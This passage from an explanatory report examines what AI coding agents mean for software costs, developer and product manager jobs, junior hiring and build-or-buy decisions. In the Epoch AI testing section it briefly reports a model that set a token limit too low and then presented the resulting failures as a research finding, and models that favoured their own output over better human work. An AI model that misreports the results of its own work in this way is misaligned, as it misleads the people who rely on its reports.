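| 90th-percentile OpenAI researcher (OpenAI) | over $1.75 million | over 780% |

Spending $89,000 on AI for an engineer raises the cost of that engineer by 40 per cent, so the software gets cheaper only if the engineer produces over 40 per cent more of it. The GitHub study found about 30 per cent more releases. At that rate, a company in the top 1 per cent would pay about 7 per cent more for each release, while a company at Uber's cap would pay about 17 per cent less. The developers on GitHub probably spent much less than $89,000 and used weaker agents, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that heavy use of agents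 can cancel the saving.

The research firm Gartner predicts that by 2028 a developer's AI tools will cost more than the average developer's salary (Constantin, 2026, *AI coding costs could top developer salaries by 2028*). But companies have already begun to resist the rising cost. Amazon and Meta have dropped leaderboards that ranked employees by the tokens they used, and ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026) describes employers cutting back in July because costs had risen without a similar jump in productivity. A cap like Uber's would keep the bill far below a salary while it lasted.

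Blanket caps can also stop work that was worth the money. MIT Technology Review suggests watching the cost per merged pull request instead, which is total spending on AI-assisted development divided by the number of changes that pass review. Firms would track rework and defects too, so that cheap but bad changes didn't look like savings. They could then use expensive models for difficult planning and cheaper ones for routine coding. This may work for many teams, since they can get last year's quality for a fraction of the price, but someone has to know which jobs are routine.

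### Small new tools and large old systems

Alderson's internal tool suits agents unusually well because it is built from scratch for few users, and whoever orders it can say fairly exactly what it should do. Malo and colleagues collected scores from Vibe Code Bench, which tests this kind of work by giving models up to five hours to build a web application from a short specification. Nine recent models scored between 86 and 92 per cent. This is the average share of functional tests that the applications passed, so many of them could still contain a fault. The benchmark also gives the models a prepared environment, and it doesn't measure security or whether the application keeps running.

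A large old system differs in most of these respects. Someone has to check each change against years of earlier decisions, many of them undocumented. Farrag cites an estimate that senior developers spend 4.3 minutes checking each AI suggestion, compared with 1.2 minutes for juniors, and argues that the burden grows as code matures. An agent also can't take in a whole large system at once, so it may break a convention set in a file it never opened. Malo and colleagues cite another benchmark, SaaSBench, on which agents still struggled to configure and connect business systems with many components.

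The other costs also differ. If a tool for six colleagues fails, they lose an afternoon, but if a payroll system fails, thousands of people go unpaid. Alderson describes the new software as almost disposable, something to throw away and rebuild if the direction was wrong. A tool that lasts six months needs hardly any maintenance, so coding makes up most of its cost and s is close to 1.

A 90 per cent cut is therefore believable for the first version of a small, self-contained tool whose failures do little harm. For a large system that customers depend on, the evidence supports a cut of perhaps 20 to 30 per cent if agents only write and test the code. The cut could be much larger if agents also take over most of the review and maintenance. Stronger agents may be able to do that, but the measurements so far don't show a cut that large.

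The invented scheduling firm's rival, which can hope for only 100 clients, faces the harder case because it has to match a finished product. The cost of that product would fall from $10 million to $1 million only if every part of the work became ten times cheaper. If 30% of the work did (s = 0.3), the rival would pay $7.3 million and need about nine years to earn it back, compared with twelve and a half before agents. If 80% did (s = 0.8), it would pay $2.8 million and need three and a half years.

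## Are AI agents replacing software developers?

If agents let one developer do the work of two, a company can make the same software with half its developers or keep them all and make twice as much. People who predict mass layoffs assume that customers need a more or less fixed amount of software, while those who predict more hiring assume that customers would order much more if it cost less. Both groups expect each product to take fewer developers, so they disagree mainly about how many more products customers will buy.

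### How much more would customers have to buy?

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. Suppose agents raise each developer's output by a factor A, and competition pushes the price of software down in proportion, to 1/A of its old level. If the elasticity is ε (epsilon), customers buy A^ε times as much as before. Each developer produces A times as much, so the number of developers changes by the factor

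A^ε ÷ A = A^(ε − 1).

With A = 2 and ε = 1.5, the price halves and customers buy 2.83 times as much software, which takes 1.41 times as many developers to make. With ε = 0.5, customers buy only 1.41 times as much, which takes 71 per cent as many developers. At ε = 1, the extra demand offsets the productivity gain and the number of developers stays the same. The table shows the change in the number of developers for three sizes of productivity gain.

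| Output per developer | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as high | −12% | 0 | +14% |
| 2 times as high | −29% | 0 | +41% |
| 10 times as high | −68% | 0 | +216% |

The first row matches the rise in releases that the GitHub study measured. Better agents make the change in each column larger but never reverse it. Even someone who expects agents to make developers ten times as productive can't predict the effect on jobs without a view about demand.

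Optimists often cite Jevons' paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons. He noticed that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, because people found so many new uses for cheaper steam power. Optimists argue that demand for developers' time could grow in the same way as AI agents make developers more efficient.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, think the demand for software is elastic enough for this to happen. Farm machinery destroyed farm jobs, they argue, because people can only eat so much. The amount of software, by contrast, has grown a millionfold, and a modern car runs on about a hundred million lines of code. They also note that people now use agents to create small one-off tools that were not worth making before.

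Those small tools are weaker support than they seem, because an accountant who makes one with an agent in an afternoon adds to the world's software without giving a developer any work. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this could happen on a large scale but expect that it won't. Enthusiasts for the languages COBOL and SQL also promised that ordinary people would soon write their own programs, but that never happened, because the hard part was making good decisions and taking responsibility for the result.

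### When customers don't get the whole saving

The formula assumes that the price falls as fast as productivity rises. If a software company has a strong moat and keeps the whole saving as profit, the price stays the same and customers buy no more than before. When productivity doubles (A = 2), half of the developers lose their jobs, however elastic demand is. A moat that protects a company's profits from AI therefore leads to more job losses among its developers.

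If developers become twice as productive, even a company that passes on all its savings may not be able to halve its price, because developers' pay is only part of what the price covers. Suppose that pay makes up half the price, and the rest covers salespeople, servers and support. The price then falls by 25 per cent. At ε = 1.5, customers buy 54 per cent more and the industry needs 23 per cent fewer developers, whereas the simple formula gives 41 per cent more. Jobs would grow only if the elasticity were above 2.4. The agents' inference bill also limits the price cut, because it uses up some of the saving.

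The formula also leaves out demand for the better or entirely new products that developers can make with agents. This favours jobs, because customers may buy more of those products even if the price stays the same.

### Cloth, steel and cars

Elasticity can also change over time. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, gives the example of textiles. During the nineteenth century, machines took over most of the labour needed to make a length of cloth. Cloth became so much cheaper, and people bought so much more of it, that the mills went on adding workers for over a century. By the middle of the twentieth century, people already had plenty of clothes, so cheaper cloth no longer brought in many extra sales and each further improvement in the machines reduced employment. Steel and cars also added workers for decades before employment fell. In these industries, ε began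 above 1 and later fell below it.

Bessen puts software in the early, growing part of this history. The real output of software per American developer rose by 150 per cent between 2003 and 2025. Total output grew faster, by about 9.3 per cent a year, so companies needed more developers. In February 2026 the United States had a record 2.5 million developers, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Output per developer grew by 3.9 per cent a year up to 2022 and 6.0 per cent a year from then to 2025, which may be an early sign of AI's effect. Since the 150 per cent gain didn't destroy jobs, Bessen sees no reason why a further gain of 50 per cent should.

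If cheaper software explained all of the growth in output, these figures would imply an elasticity of about 2. The true figure is probably lower, because smartphones, online shopping and a growing economy would have raised demand for software at any price. Bessen's numbers are therefore compatible with an elasticity below 1 if other factors happened to keep raising demand, although that is less likely over more than 20 years.

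According to Bessen, the growth could end if customers stop wanting new or better software, as they did with cloth, or if making software no longer takes any human labour. Bessen expects neither soon, because people still have to design products and check that the code does what they intended. If agents took over both tasks, the formula would no longer apply, because extra demand would create work only for agents.

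### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Several technology companies have said that AI let them cut staff. In February 2026 Block, the company behind the payment services Square and Cash App, announced 4,000 layoffs. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made smaller and flatter teams possible and cited the models' improvement in late 2025. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Block had more than tripled its headcount during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist at Block, wrote that AI had brought "very limited gains in productivity".

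Snap laid off about 1,000 people in April. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, gave AI as the main reason and said it generated 65 per cent of the company's new code. But Snap has lost money in every full year since it went public in 2017, and an activist investor had been campaigning for cost cuts. The layoffs also included 150 jobs of many kinds in its augmented reality division, whereas a company replacing people with coding agents would presumably cut programmers in every division.

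Intuit, which makes accounting and tax software, said in May that it would cut 3,000 jobs. It announced deals with the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time, and news reports attributed the layoffs to AI. Intuit's chief executive said "none of it had to do with AI" and that the company was removing management layers and jobs that were mostly coordination.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of the stories of AI-driven software layoffs they examined held up, and they have shown that the companies had other reasons to cut jobs. It is harder to show that AI made no difference, because a company that is short of money may lay off more people if it believes that agents can do their work.

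Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives around the world, published in January 2026. Only 2 per cent had made large staff cuts because of AI their organisation was already using. Another 21 per cent had made large cuts in anticipation of AI's effects, and 39 per cent had made small or moderate cuts for the same reason. Narayanan and Kapoor take the gap between actual use and anticipation as a sign that executives believe misleading stories about AI. The executives may also have acted early, because agents have improved a good deal since the survey. The reason for the cuts affects whether the jobs come back.

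Since March 2025, the notice that New York State employers must file before a mass layoff has included a box to tick if AI is a cause. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none ticked the box. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers covered by the notices. Companies gain nothing by ticking the box, so the notices probably understate AI's role. Press releases probably overstate it, because a company can impress investors by crediting AI with its layoffs.

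The most widely quoted count of job cuts comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off people find new jobs. It adds up the cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. The table takes its totals from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, and its AI figures from International Business Times' *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* (2026) and Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

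| 2026 | All announced cuts | Cuts attributed to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

Employers blamed AI for 2.6 times as many job cuts as in the first 11 months of 2025, while their total cuts fell by 41 per cent. They have blamed AI for 214,218 cuts since 2023. The monthly number varies widely, probably because a few large announcements can decide the total. In November, makers of consumer products and insurers announced most of the cuts blamed on AI. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030 and named AI among its reasons. Few of those workers can be software developers.

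Technology companies had announced 178,450 job cuts this year by the end of November, more than any other industry and 16 per cent more than a year earlier. Their November cuts, however, were 44 per cent lower than in November 2025. *Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, 2026) reports a separate count by the recruitment site TrueUp of 196,349 people by 23 October. Both counts cover everyone who works at a technology company, including salespeople and recruiters, and both include announced cuts that may never take place.

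AI can also lead to layoffs without doing the work of the people laid off. Chegg, which sells homework help, and Stack Overflow, where programmers ask each other questions, laid off staff because their customers now ask a chatbot instead. Companies may also lay off developers to pay for agents, and those jobs are lost even if the agents turn out to be disappointing. Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks layoffs, said in April that employers were spending the money for certain roles on AI, whether or not AI was replacing the people in them.

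### Employment and job adverts

Workforces can also shrink without layoffs, so the number of people employed is a better guide. Malo and colleagues report that American software publishers employed 652,900 people in August 2026, 1.7 per cent below their peak of 664,300 in November 2022. That figure includes all the publishers' staff, not only developers, and leaves out most software engineers, who work in-house at banks, hospitals, carmakers and other companies that don't sell software.

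Counts of software developers differ. Bessen's shows strong growth since 2022, but ADP Research, part of the payroll company ADP, found that the United States employed fewer developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. The two counts cover different years, and ADP's is based on its clients' payrolls, which lean towards larger firms. If small firms and startups have done much of the recent hiring, ADP would miss some of it.

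A growing workforce could still be smaller than it would have been without AI. Economists at the Federal Reserve, whose work Narayanan and Kapoor describe, estimated that employment of software engineers has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release than it otherwise would have. After three years, that would leave roughly 9 per cent fewer jobs. The method can't count the self-employed, so some of the developers missing from the count may have started their own businesses.

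A gap of that size is hard to explain by productivity alone. For most of those three years developers had autocomplete, which raised releases by about 10 per cent in the GitHub study. Even if customers had bought no extra software, a 10 per cent gain would have cut the number of developers by only 9 per cent. Either productivity rose more than releases did, or something else reduced hiring. Employers may have hired fewer developers because they expected AI to improve.

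Job adverts fell much further than employment. The job site Indeed's index of postings for US software developers stood at 233.9 in February 2022. By the time ChatGPT came out that November, it had fallen to 142.5, a drop of 39 per cent that generative AI can't have caused. It fell further, to 61.1 in May 2025, and then rose to 78.1 in October 2026, according to International Business Times. Malo and colleagues calculate that postings have risen by 16 per cent since January 2025.

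Most developers got access to agents in the same months that job postings began to recover. If agents were replacing developers on a large scale, postings should have kept falling. But postings are a less reliable sign of hiring than they used to be, because generative AI makes them easy to write and some employers now post jobs they have little intention of filling.

### Interest rates, overhiring and tax

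Employers had several reasons to stop hiring developers in 2022, before they had useful AI. Interest rates began to rise that March. Software companies pay developers now in the hope of income years later, so higher rates make their projects less attractive and investors less willing to fund them. Many companies, including Block, had also hired far more people during the pandemic than they turned out to need.

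US tax law changed in the same year. Companies had been able to deduct the whole cost of developing software in the year they spent the money, but from 2022 they had to spread the deduction over several years. A startup that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers could now owe tax despite making no profit.

These causes explain the timing of the first fall in postings better than AI does, but they are a poorer explanation for anything that got worse after interest rates peaked. The wider job market is also weak, so developers who can't find work now aren't necessarily losing out to agents. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that economists had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs that month.

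The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of computer programmers, who write code to somebody else's specification, to fall by 7 per cent between 2025 and 2035, partly because of AI, according to International Business Times. It expects the number of software developers, who design whole systems, to keep growing. Programmers' jobs were disappearing long before AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is speeding up that decline but leaving developers the work of deciding what to build and taking responsibility for it.

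### Fewer jobs for beginners

The strongest evidence of harm concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with. Software developers are in the most exposed group, along with accountants and customer service staff.

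Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. By the end, the exposed jobs had 89 young workers for every 110 there would have been if they had kept pace with the others, a shortfall of 19 per cent, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. Older workers show no such gap, and the number aged 35 to 49 in the exposed jobs grew by about 10 per cent.

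Employers have done this by hiring fewer young people. Since 2022, young workers in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them, as have young workers in other jobs. If a firm has 100 developers, loses a tenth of them each year and hires only four replacements a year, it will have about 84 after three years, and layoff counts won't include the decline. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to prefer this route because dismissals are expensive and hurt morale, and because the people who leave take with them the knowledge of the company's systems needed to direct agents well.

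Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested other explanations for the gap. It barely changed when they allowed for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. It also remained when they left out technology firms and computer occupations, so neither the software tax rule nor overhiring at technology companies can account for it. Because the 19 per cent also covers other occupations, it does not measure what has happened to developers in particular. According to other Stanford research cited by International Business Times, employment among developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 20 per cent since 2024.

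One test weakened the result. Exposed jobs tend to need a degree, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs fell from 18 percentage points to 9. One possible explanation is that schooling disrupted by the pandemic might have made recent graduates less attractive to employers. Alternatively, AI may be best at the kind of knowledge a degree provides, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate.

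Exposed jobs had also boomed during the pandemic and were already declining before ChatGPT. But by November 2022 they had returned to their pre-boom level relative to other jobs, and they have since fallen about 17 points below it. If the decline were only the end of the boom, it should have stopped at that level.

The gap also looks much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 per cent in ADP's payroll records but only 2 per cent in a large government survey, where it could have been zero. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) trace the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to revisions in the survey. They describe their results as early indicators and don't claim that AI caused the gap.

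Comparing individual firms gives stronger evidence about cause. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used online résumés to follow 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms, and updated the results in May 2026. They counted firms as adopters if they had advertised for somebody to build generative AI into their work, which 10,433 had done by March 2025. Junior employment followed the same trend at adopters and other firms until the end of 2022. It then fell by about 9 per cent at adopters, relative to other firms, over six quarters. Senior employment showed no break in trend. Here too the cause was slower hiring, and juniors at adopters became less likely to leave.

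The pattern is similar in Sweden. ProMarket, an economics publication, describes evidence that employers there whose work is highly exposed to AI are cutting junior jobs by not replacing people who leave, without large numbers of dismissals. Swedish law makes it hard to dismiss established staff, which would encourage a hiring freeze in any case, but American employers have mostly done the same even though they can dismiss people far more easily.

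Hosseini and Lichtinger find that junior jobs began to fall surprisingly early, in the first quarter of 2023. AI could do much less of a junior's work then, about two years before coding agents reached a mass market. The researchers suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon, since it is cheaper not to hire somebody than to dismiss them later. They can't test this directly, but it is consistent with executives cutting staff in anticipation of AI. If those firms overestimated AI, junior hiring could recover. But the gap in the payroll data kept widening in the year to June 2026, when agents could do many of the tasks that companies used to give beginners.

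The loss of those tasks could eventually hurt employers too. Senior developers learned to judge code partly by fixing small faults and having colleagues correct their work, and companies now rely on that judgement to review what agents produce. One company can save money by hiring only experienced developers trained elsewhere, but if every company does this, nobody trains the next generation.

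## What happens to product managers and designers?

If companies now value senior developers mainly for their judgement, product managers and designers ought to gain from AI agents, because judging what to build was always their job. But agents can also draft a specification or mock up a screen, so a developer with an agent may no longer need a colleague for either. There is much less evidence on which effect is stronger than there is on how agents affect developers. It consists mainly of counts of job adverts, tests of what agents can do, and one good experiment at a consumer goods company.

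### Six kinds of product work

The table divides product work into six tasks and gives a rough judgement of how far agents had got with each by late 2026.

| Task | What agents do well | What people still do better |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what users need | Find and summarise what users have written | Ask about problems nobody has written down |
| Choosing what to build | Suggest good ideas | Pick the best one for this company |
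| Writing specifications | Turn notes into a full draft | Notice what the notes leave out |
| Prototyping | Build a working web application in hours | Keep the design simple |
| Testing | Check that each feature works | Judge whether users will want it |
| Coordinating people | Update records, draft messages | Settle disagreements, take responsibility |

Agents are best at building prototypes and doing the mechanical part of testing. Recent models built mostly working web applications on Vibe Code Bench, so a product manager can often show customers a working prototype instead of a drawing. OpenAI advertises that GPT-6 Astra can create a website and then check that all its features work. The model scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of general computer use, so it still gets a lot wrong.

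A quick prototype can also mislead the person who made it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, who thinks chief executives overrate AI because they can build a prototype themselves but don't see the 90 per cent of the work needed to finish the product.

Visual design is harder to score. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as graphic design, web applications and architecture. A project counts as automated only if human judges find the agent's work at least as good as a paid professional's. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the best agent's rate rose from 2.5 to 16 per cent in the eight months to July 2026. That rate covers many kinds of freelance work, not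 just software design.

An agent can write a long specification in minutes, but the hard part is knowing what to put in it. Suppose a client of the invented scheduling firm complains that the calendar is slow. An agent can specify a faster calendar, but a product manager who calls the client may learn that the calendar is fine and that the client's managers need an import button because they retype every shift from a spreadsheet.

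### More product managers or fewer?

When code was expensive, developers' time limited how much a company could build. If code becomes cheap, the limit shifts to the time of the people who decide what is worth building, and a company that wants to use its new capacity needs more of them. Fortune (2026) reports that Narayanan illustrates this with a slide of two hamburgers. In the one labelled "With AI", the patty, which stands for coding and debugging, is much thinner, and the buns, "decide" and "deliver", are thicker. The head of product at Yahoo Finance said "It's totally that" on seeing the slide.

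The opposing view is that agents will do enough product work for one person to cover all of it. A developer could ask an agent for the specification and the screens, or a product manager could ask one for the code, and the company would employ only one of them.

The disagreement depends on how much software firms want and whether agents also make product managers more productive. Suppose the scheduling firm has eight developers and one product manager, who can just keep them supplied with work, and agents double each developer's output. If the firm wants the same amount of software, it keeps four developers and the product manager. If it wants twice as much, it keeps all eight and hires a second product manager. Either way, it has more product managers per developer than before. But if agents also double what a product manager can do, the firm that wants no more software has only half a product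 manager's work left, and it may well give it to a developer.

The formula for developers' jobs extends to this case. A is still the gain in developers' output and ε the price elasticity of demand. If agents multiply each product manager's output by P, the number of product managers changes by the factor

A^ε ÷ P.

With A = 2, product jobs grow if P is below 2.83 when ε is 1.5, but only if P is below 1.41 when ε is 0.5. Both thresholds are somewhat too high, because the price would fall by less than half. Nobody has measured P, so the argument depends on how much of the decision-making can be taken over by agents.

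### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into deciding (framing the problem, specifying, planning), executing (design and implementation) and delivering (testing, integration, maintenance). They argue that AI has shrunk the executing work, but that deciding and delivering are hard to automate for reasons that better models won't remove.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that deciding is hard to automate because it means weighing users' needs, market signals, the organisation's priorities and sometimes regulation. They cite Fred Brooks's 40-year-old essay *No Silver Bullet*, which separated accidental complexity, such as clumsy programming languages, from the essential complexity of saying exactly what software should do. Better tools remove only the accidental kind. Narayanan and Kapoor expect agents to take over more and more decisions, but they argue that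 a decision any company can delegate no longer gives anyone an advantage. They think people will then move on to harder decisions, and they see no end to this because software keeps getting more complex.

On delivery, they argue that somebody has to answer for software that fails, and that person has to understand it first. They think society can keep people accountable through law and shared norms even if agents become reliable enough to work alone. They also cite SWE-chat, a set of logged sessions between open-source developers and coding agents. The developers asked for help understanding existing code 19 per cent of the time and for new code 13 per cent of the time, but they had volunteered to share their sessions and may not be typical.

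Accountability is the most durable of these reasons because it doesn't depend on what agents can do. But it doesn't protect product managers in particular, since the accountable person could be a developer or the head of the company. That person could also answer for several products if agents made each one quicker to understand.

The claim that people will always move up to harder decisions is weaker. It assumes there will always be decisions that people make better than agents, which is the point in dispute. Even if it is right, good decisions could stay valuable while fewer people make them. A company might want one excellent product manager where it used to employ five adequate ones. Decisions are also hard today partly because the relevant facts are in phone calls and people's heads. A company could remove some of that difficulty by recording its customer calls and letting an agent read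 the transcripts.

It is also unclear whether designers belong with the people who decide. Narayanan and Kapoor put design in the middle layer, though they probably mean the design of code as much as the design of screens. Designers who choose which problem a screen should solve are deciding, but those who draw screens to someone else's brief are mostly executing.

### Testing agents on judgement

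Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's work, which is closer to product work than most benchmarks are. It graded the models by the standards it applies to its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The test covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65 per cent each, and Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

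The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clean one. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22 per cent of runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A product manager would make the same mistake by blaming low sign-ups on a lack of interest when the sign-up form was broken.

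In November, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that newer models still didn't meet the employee standard on any task. On research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious weakness when they have to choose between options.

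These are failures at deciding, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, but they look like ordinary limits of ability, and newer models have been overcoming some such limits. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 per cent in the November test. Epoch AI had already dropped one basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Better models therefore seem able to take over at least some of the judgement that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to stay with people, though someone still has to answer for the result.

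### An experiment at Procter & Gamble

The best evidence on whether one person with AI can cover two jobs comes from outside software. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) describes an experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. The company develops products in small teams that pair technical staff from research and development with commercial staff, much as software companies pair developers with product managers.

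Each participant spent a day on a real problem from their own business unit, such as a new product or new packaging. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in a mixed pair, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Everyone had to write five ideas, choose one and develop it into a proposal. Expert judges, who didn't know which group a proposal came from, scored its quality from 1 to 10.

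The table shows how far each group's average score was above that of people working alone without AI, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). Assuming scores follow a bell curve, the last column gives the share of proposals from people working alone without AI that the group's average proposal would beat.

| Group | Gain in quality (standard deviations) | Beats about |
|---|---|---|
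| Pair without AI | 0.24 | 60% |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 64% |
| Pair with AI | 0.39 | 65% |

One person with AI therefore did as well as a pair without it, and giving that person a colleague barely raised the average. Without AI, technical staff working alone tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI the two groups' proposals were about equally technical. Employees who rarely worked on new products, when working alone with AI, matched pairs that included someone more experienced.

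These results support the view that one person can absorb a colleague's role, but pairs with AI were the most likely to produce an outstanding proposal. About 15 per cent of their proposals ranked in the top tenth, compared with 8 per cent from people working alone with AI and 6 per cent from people working alone without it. The difference between the two AI groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

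Pairs without AI picked the best of their five ideas about half the time, compared with about 37 per cent for people with AI and 20 per cent for random choice. The AI users still ended up with better proposals, because all their ideas were better to start with. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the tool's feedback on people's first ideas may have been flattering, or that people may have understood ideas less well when AI had helped to write them. They also note that participants may not have used AI to choose.

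The experiment is a limited guide to software jobs. It tested proposals rather than finished products, so nobody knows which would have sold. The proposals written with AI were more than twice as long as the others, which may have impressed the judges. The experiment also used GPT-4, which is far weaker than the agents of late 2026, and its one-day workshop left out the months of persuading and coordinating that take up much of a product manager's time.

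### What the job adverts show

*State of the product job market in early 2026* (Rachitsky, 2026) uses data from TrueUp, which tracks openings at more than 9,000 technology companies and startups. In March 2026 there were over 7,300 openings for product managers, 75 per cent more than at the low point in early 2023 and the most since 2022. There were about 5,700 openings for designers, a number that had barely changed in three years. Until mid-2023 companies advertised more jobs for designers than for product managers, but by March 2026 there were 1.27 product manager openings for every designer opening.

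There were more than 67,000 openings for engineers, or about nine for each product manager opening. This is the closest these figures come to a ratio of engineers to product managers, though it compares vacancies, not people at work. If cheap code were making companies want more product managers per engineer, the ratio should fall over time, but a single month can't show a trend.

Rachitsky guesses that design has lagged because engineers with AI move so fast that they have less opportunity and less desire to go through the usual design process. That may be part of the reason now, but it can't explain the start of the plateau, which came about two years before coding agents reached a mass market.

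The growth in product jobs is also less reassuring than it looks. In April, TrueUp (2026) classed about one in six product manager openings as AI jobs, so some of the rise probably reflects the investment boom in AI companies. Nearly two-thirds of the openings were for senior staff or above, and fewer than 2 per cent were internships. Mind the Product's *What the data tells us about tech and PM lay offs* (2026) puts the market 28 per cent below its peak of four years earlier and reports complaints from product managers about year-long searches and adverts for jobs that don't exist. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, quotes Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb as saying that everyone with an open position "is drowning in applicants right now".

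### Firms that merge the roles

Some companies now advertise for a "product engineer", a developer who also decides what a product should do and is responsible for its results. *The Three Eras of Software*, by Cheesecake Labs, a company that builds software for clients, lists Stripe, Linear and Vercel among the companies that hire them, but gives no numbers. A company can also hire product engineers without cutting product managers.

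McKinsey's *AI-powered software development* describes the same change in general terms, saying that the companies with real gains from AI have smaller teams and broader roles. McKinsey has an interest in that conclusion because it advises companies on reorganising, and companies that reorganise well may gain more from AI because they are better run. Intuit's cuts to coordination jobs are a more concrete example, but the company denied any link with AI.

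None of this measures how many firms have merged product, design and engineering, or what happened to the people affected. The adverts suggest that merging hadn't become widespread by the spring of 2026, since openings for product managers were still rising. They show less about what the job involves, because a company that expects its next product manager to design the screens and build the first version with an agent will probably still advertise for a product manager.

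## Will customers build their own software instead of buying it?

A product manager who can build a working tool with an agent could work for a customer instead of a software vendor. Hospitals, shipping firms and city councils employ people who know exactly what they want from a program, but until recently most of them had to rent the closest product available. If agents let them build the program themselves, vendors will have to compete with their own customers.

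### Why companies have usually bought

Economists call the choice between building something and buying it the make-or-buy decision. In 1937 Ronald Coase asked why companies exist when people could contract with one another for each piece of work. He answered that using a market has costs, such as finding a supplier and agreeing terms, and that a company does a job itself when organising it internally costs less.

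Oliver Williamson later worked out which jobs a company should do itself, and the most important factor is how specialised the investment is. If a vendor tailors a program to one factory's machines and the factory comes to depend on it, the vendor can raise the price because the factory has no other supplier. The theory therefore predicts that companies will make the software that only they need and buy the software that everyone needs. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) applies this theory to AI agents and reports that research on outsourcing broadly supports the prediction.

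Vendors of general software also had a big cost advantage. The invented scheduling firm spent $10 million on its product, or $10,000 for each of its 1,000 clients. A client building the same product would have had to spend the whole $10 million. With agents, vendors can still spread their costs across clients, but they have less to spread. If agents cut the fixed cost to $1 million, the most a client can save on development by buying falls from $9.99 million to $999,000.

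A customer may also need only a small part of the product, so Malo and colleagues compare building and buying one workflow at a time. An organisation that uses a professional image editor only to crop pictures, remove backgrounds and export files could replace it with a tool that does only those jobs.

### The full cost of each choice

Malo and colleagues write the cost of buying software for T months as

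Σp + I + A + S.

Here p is the monthly price, I is the cost of connecting the product to the customer's other systems, and A is the cost of administering it. S is the cost of lock-in, such as having to accept a price rise because leaving is too much trouble.

A customer who builds its own software pays for implementation, verification, migration, hosting and maintenance, and bears the expected cost of failures. Hosting includes inference costs only if the software itself uses AI when it runs, regardless of whether agents wrote it.

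Building software makes sense when the cost of building it, plus an adjustment Δ (delta) for things that are hard to price, is lower than the cost of buying it. Δ is positive for a customer who values the vendor's convenience and reputation, and negative for one who would rather control its own tools.

Nobody has measured these terms for a real product, so these numbers are only an illustration. A company rents 50 seats of a project-tracking program at $30 a month each, which comes to $54,000 over three years. Its own version would cost $6,000 to implement, $6,000 to verify and $1,000 a month to host and maintain, which adds $36,000 over the same period. The company also estimates a one-in-five chance of a failure that would cost $50,000, which adds $10,000 on average. Building therefore costs $58,000, or $4,000 more than buying. The example leaves out the cost of migration if the company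 builds, and the costs of integration, administration and lock-in if it buys.

The table shows how many seats the company would need before building became cheaper. Each seat costs $1,080 over the three years.

| Assumption | Cost of building | Building is cheaper from |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $58,000 | 54 seats |
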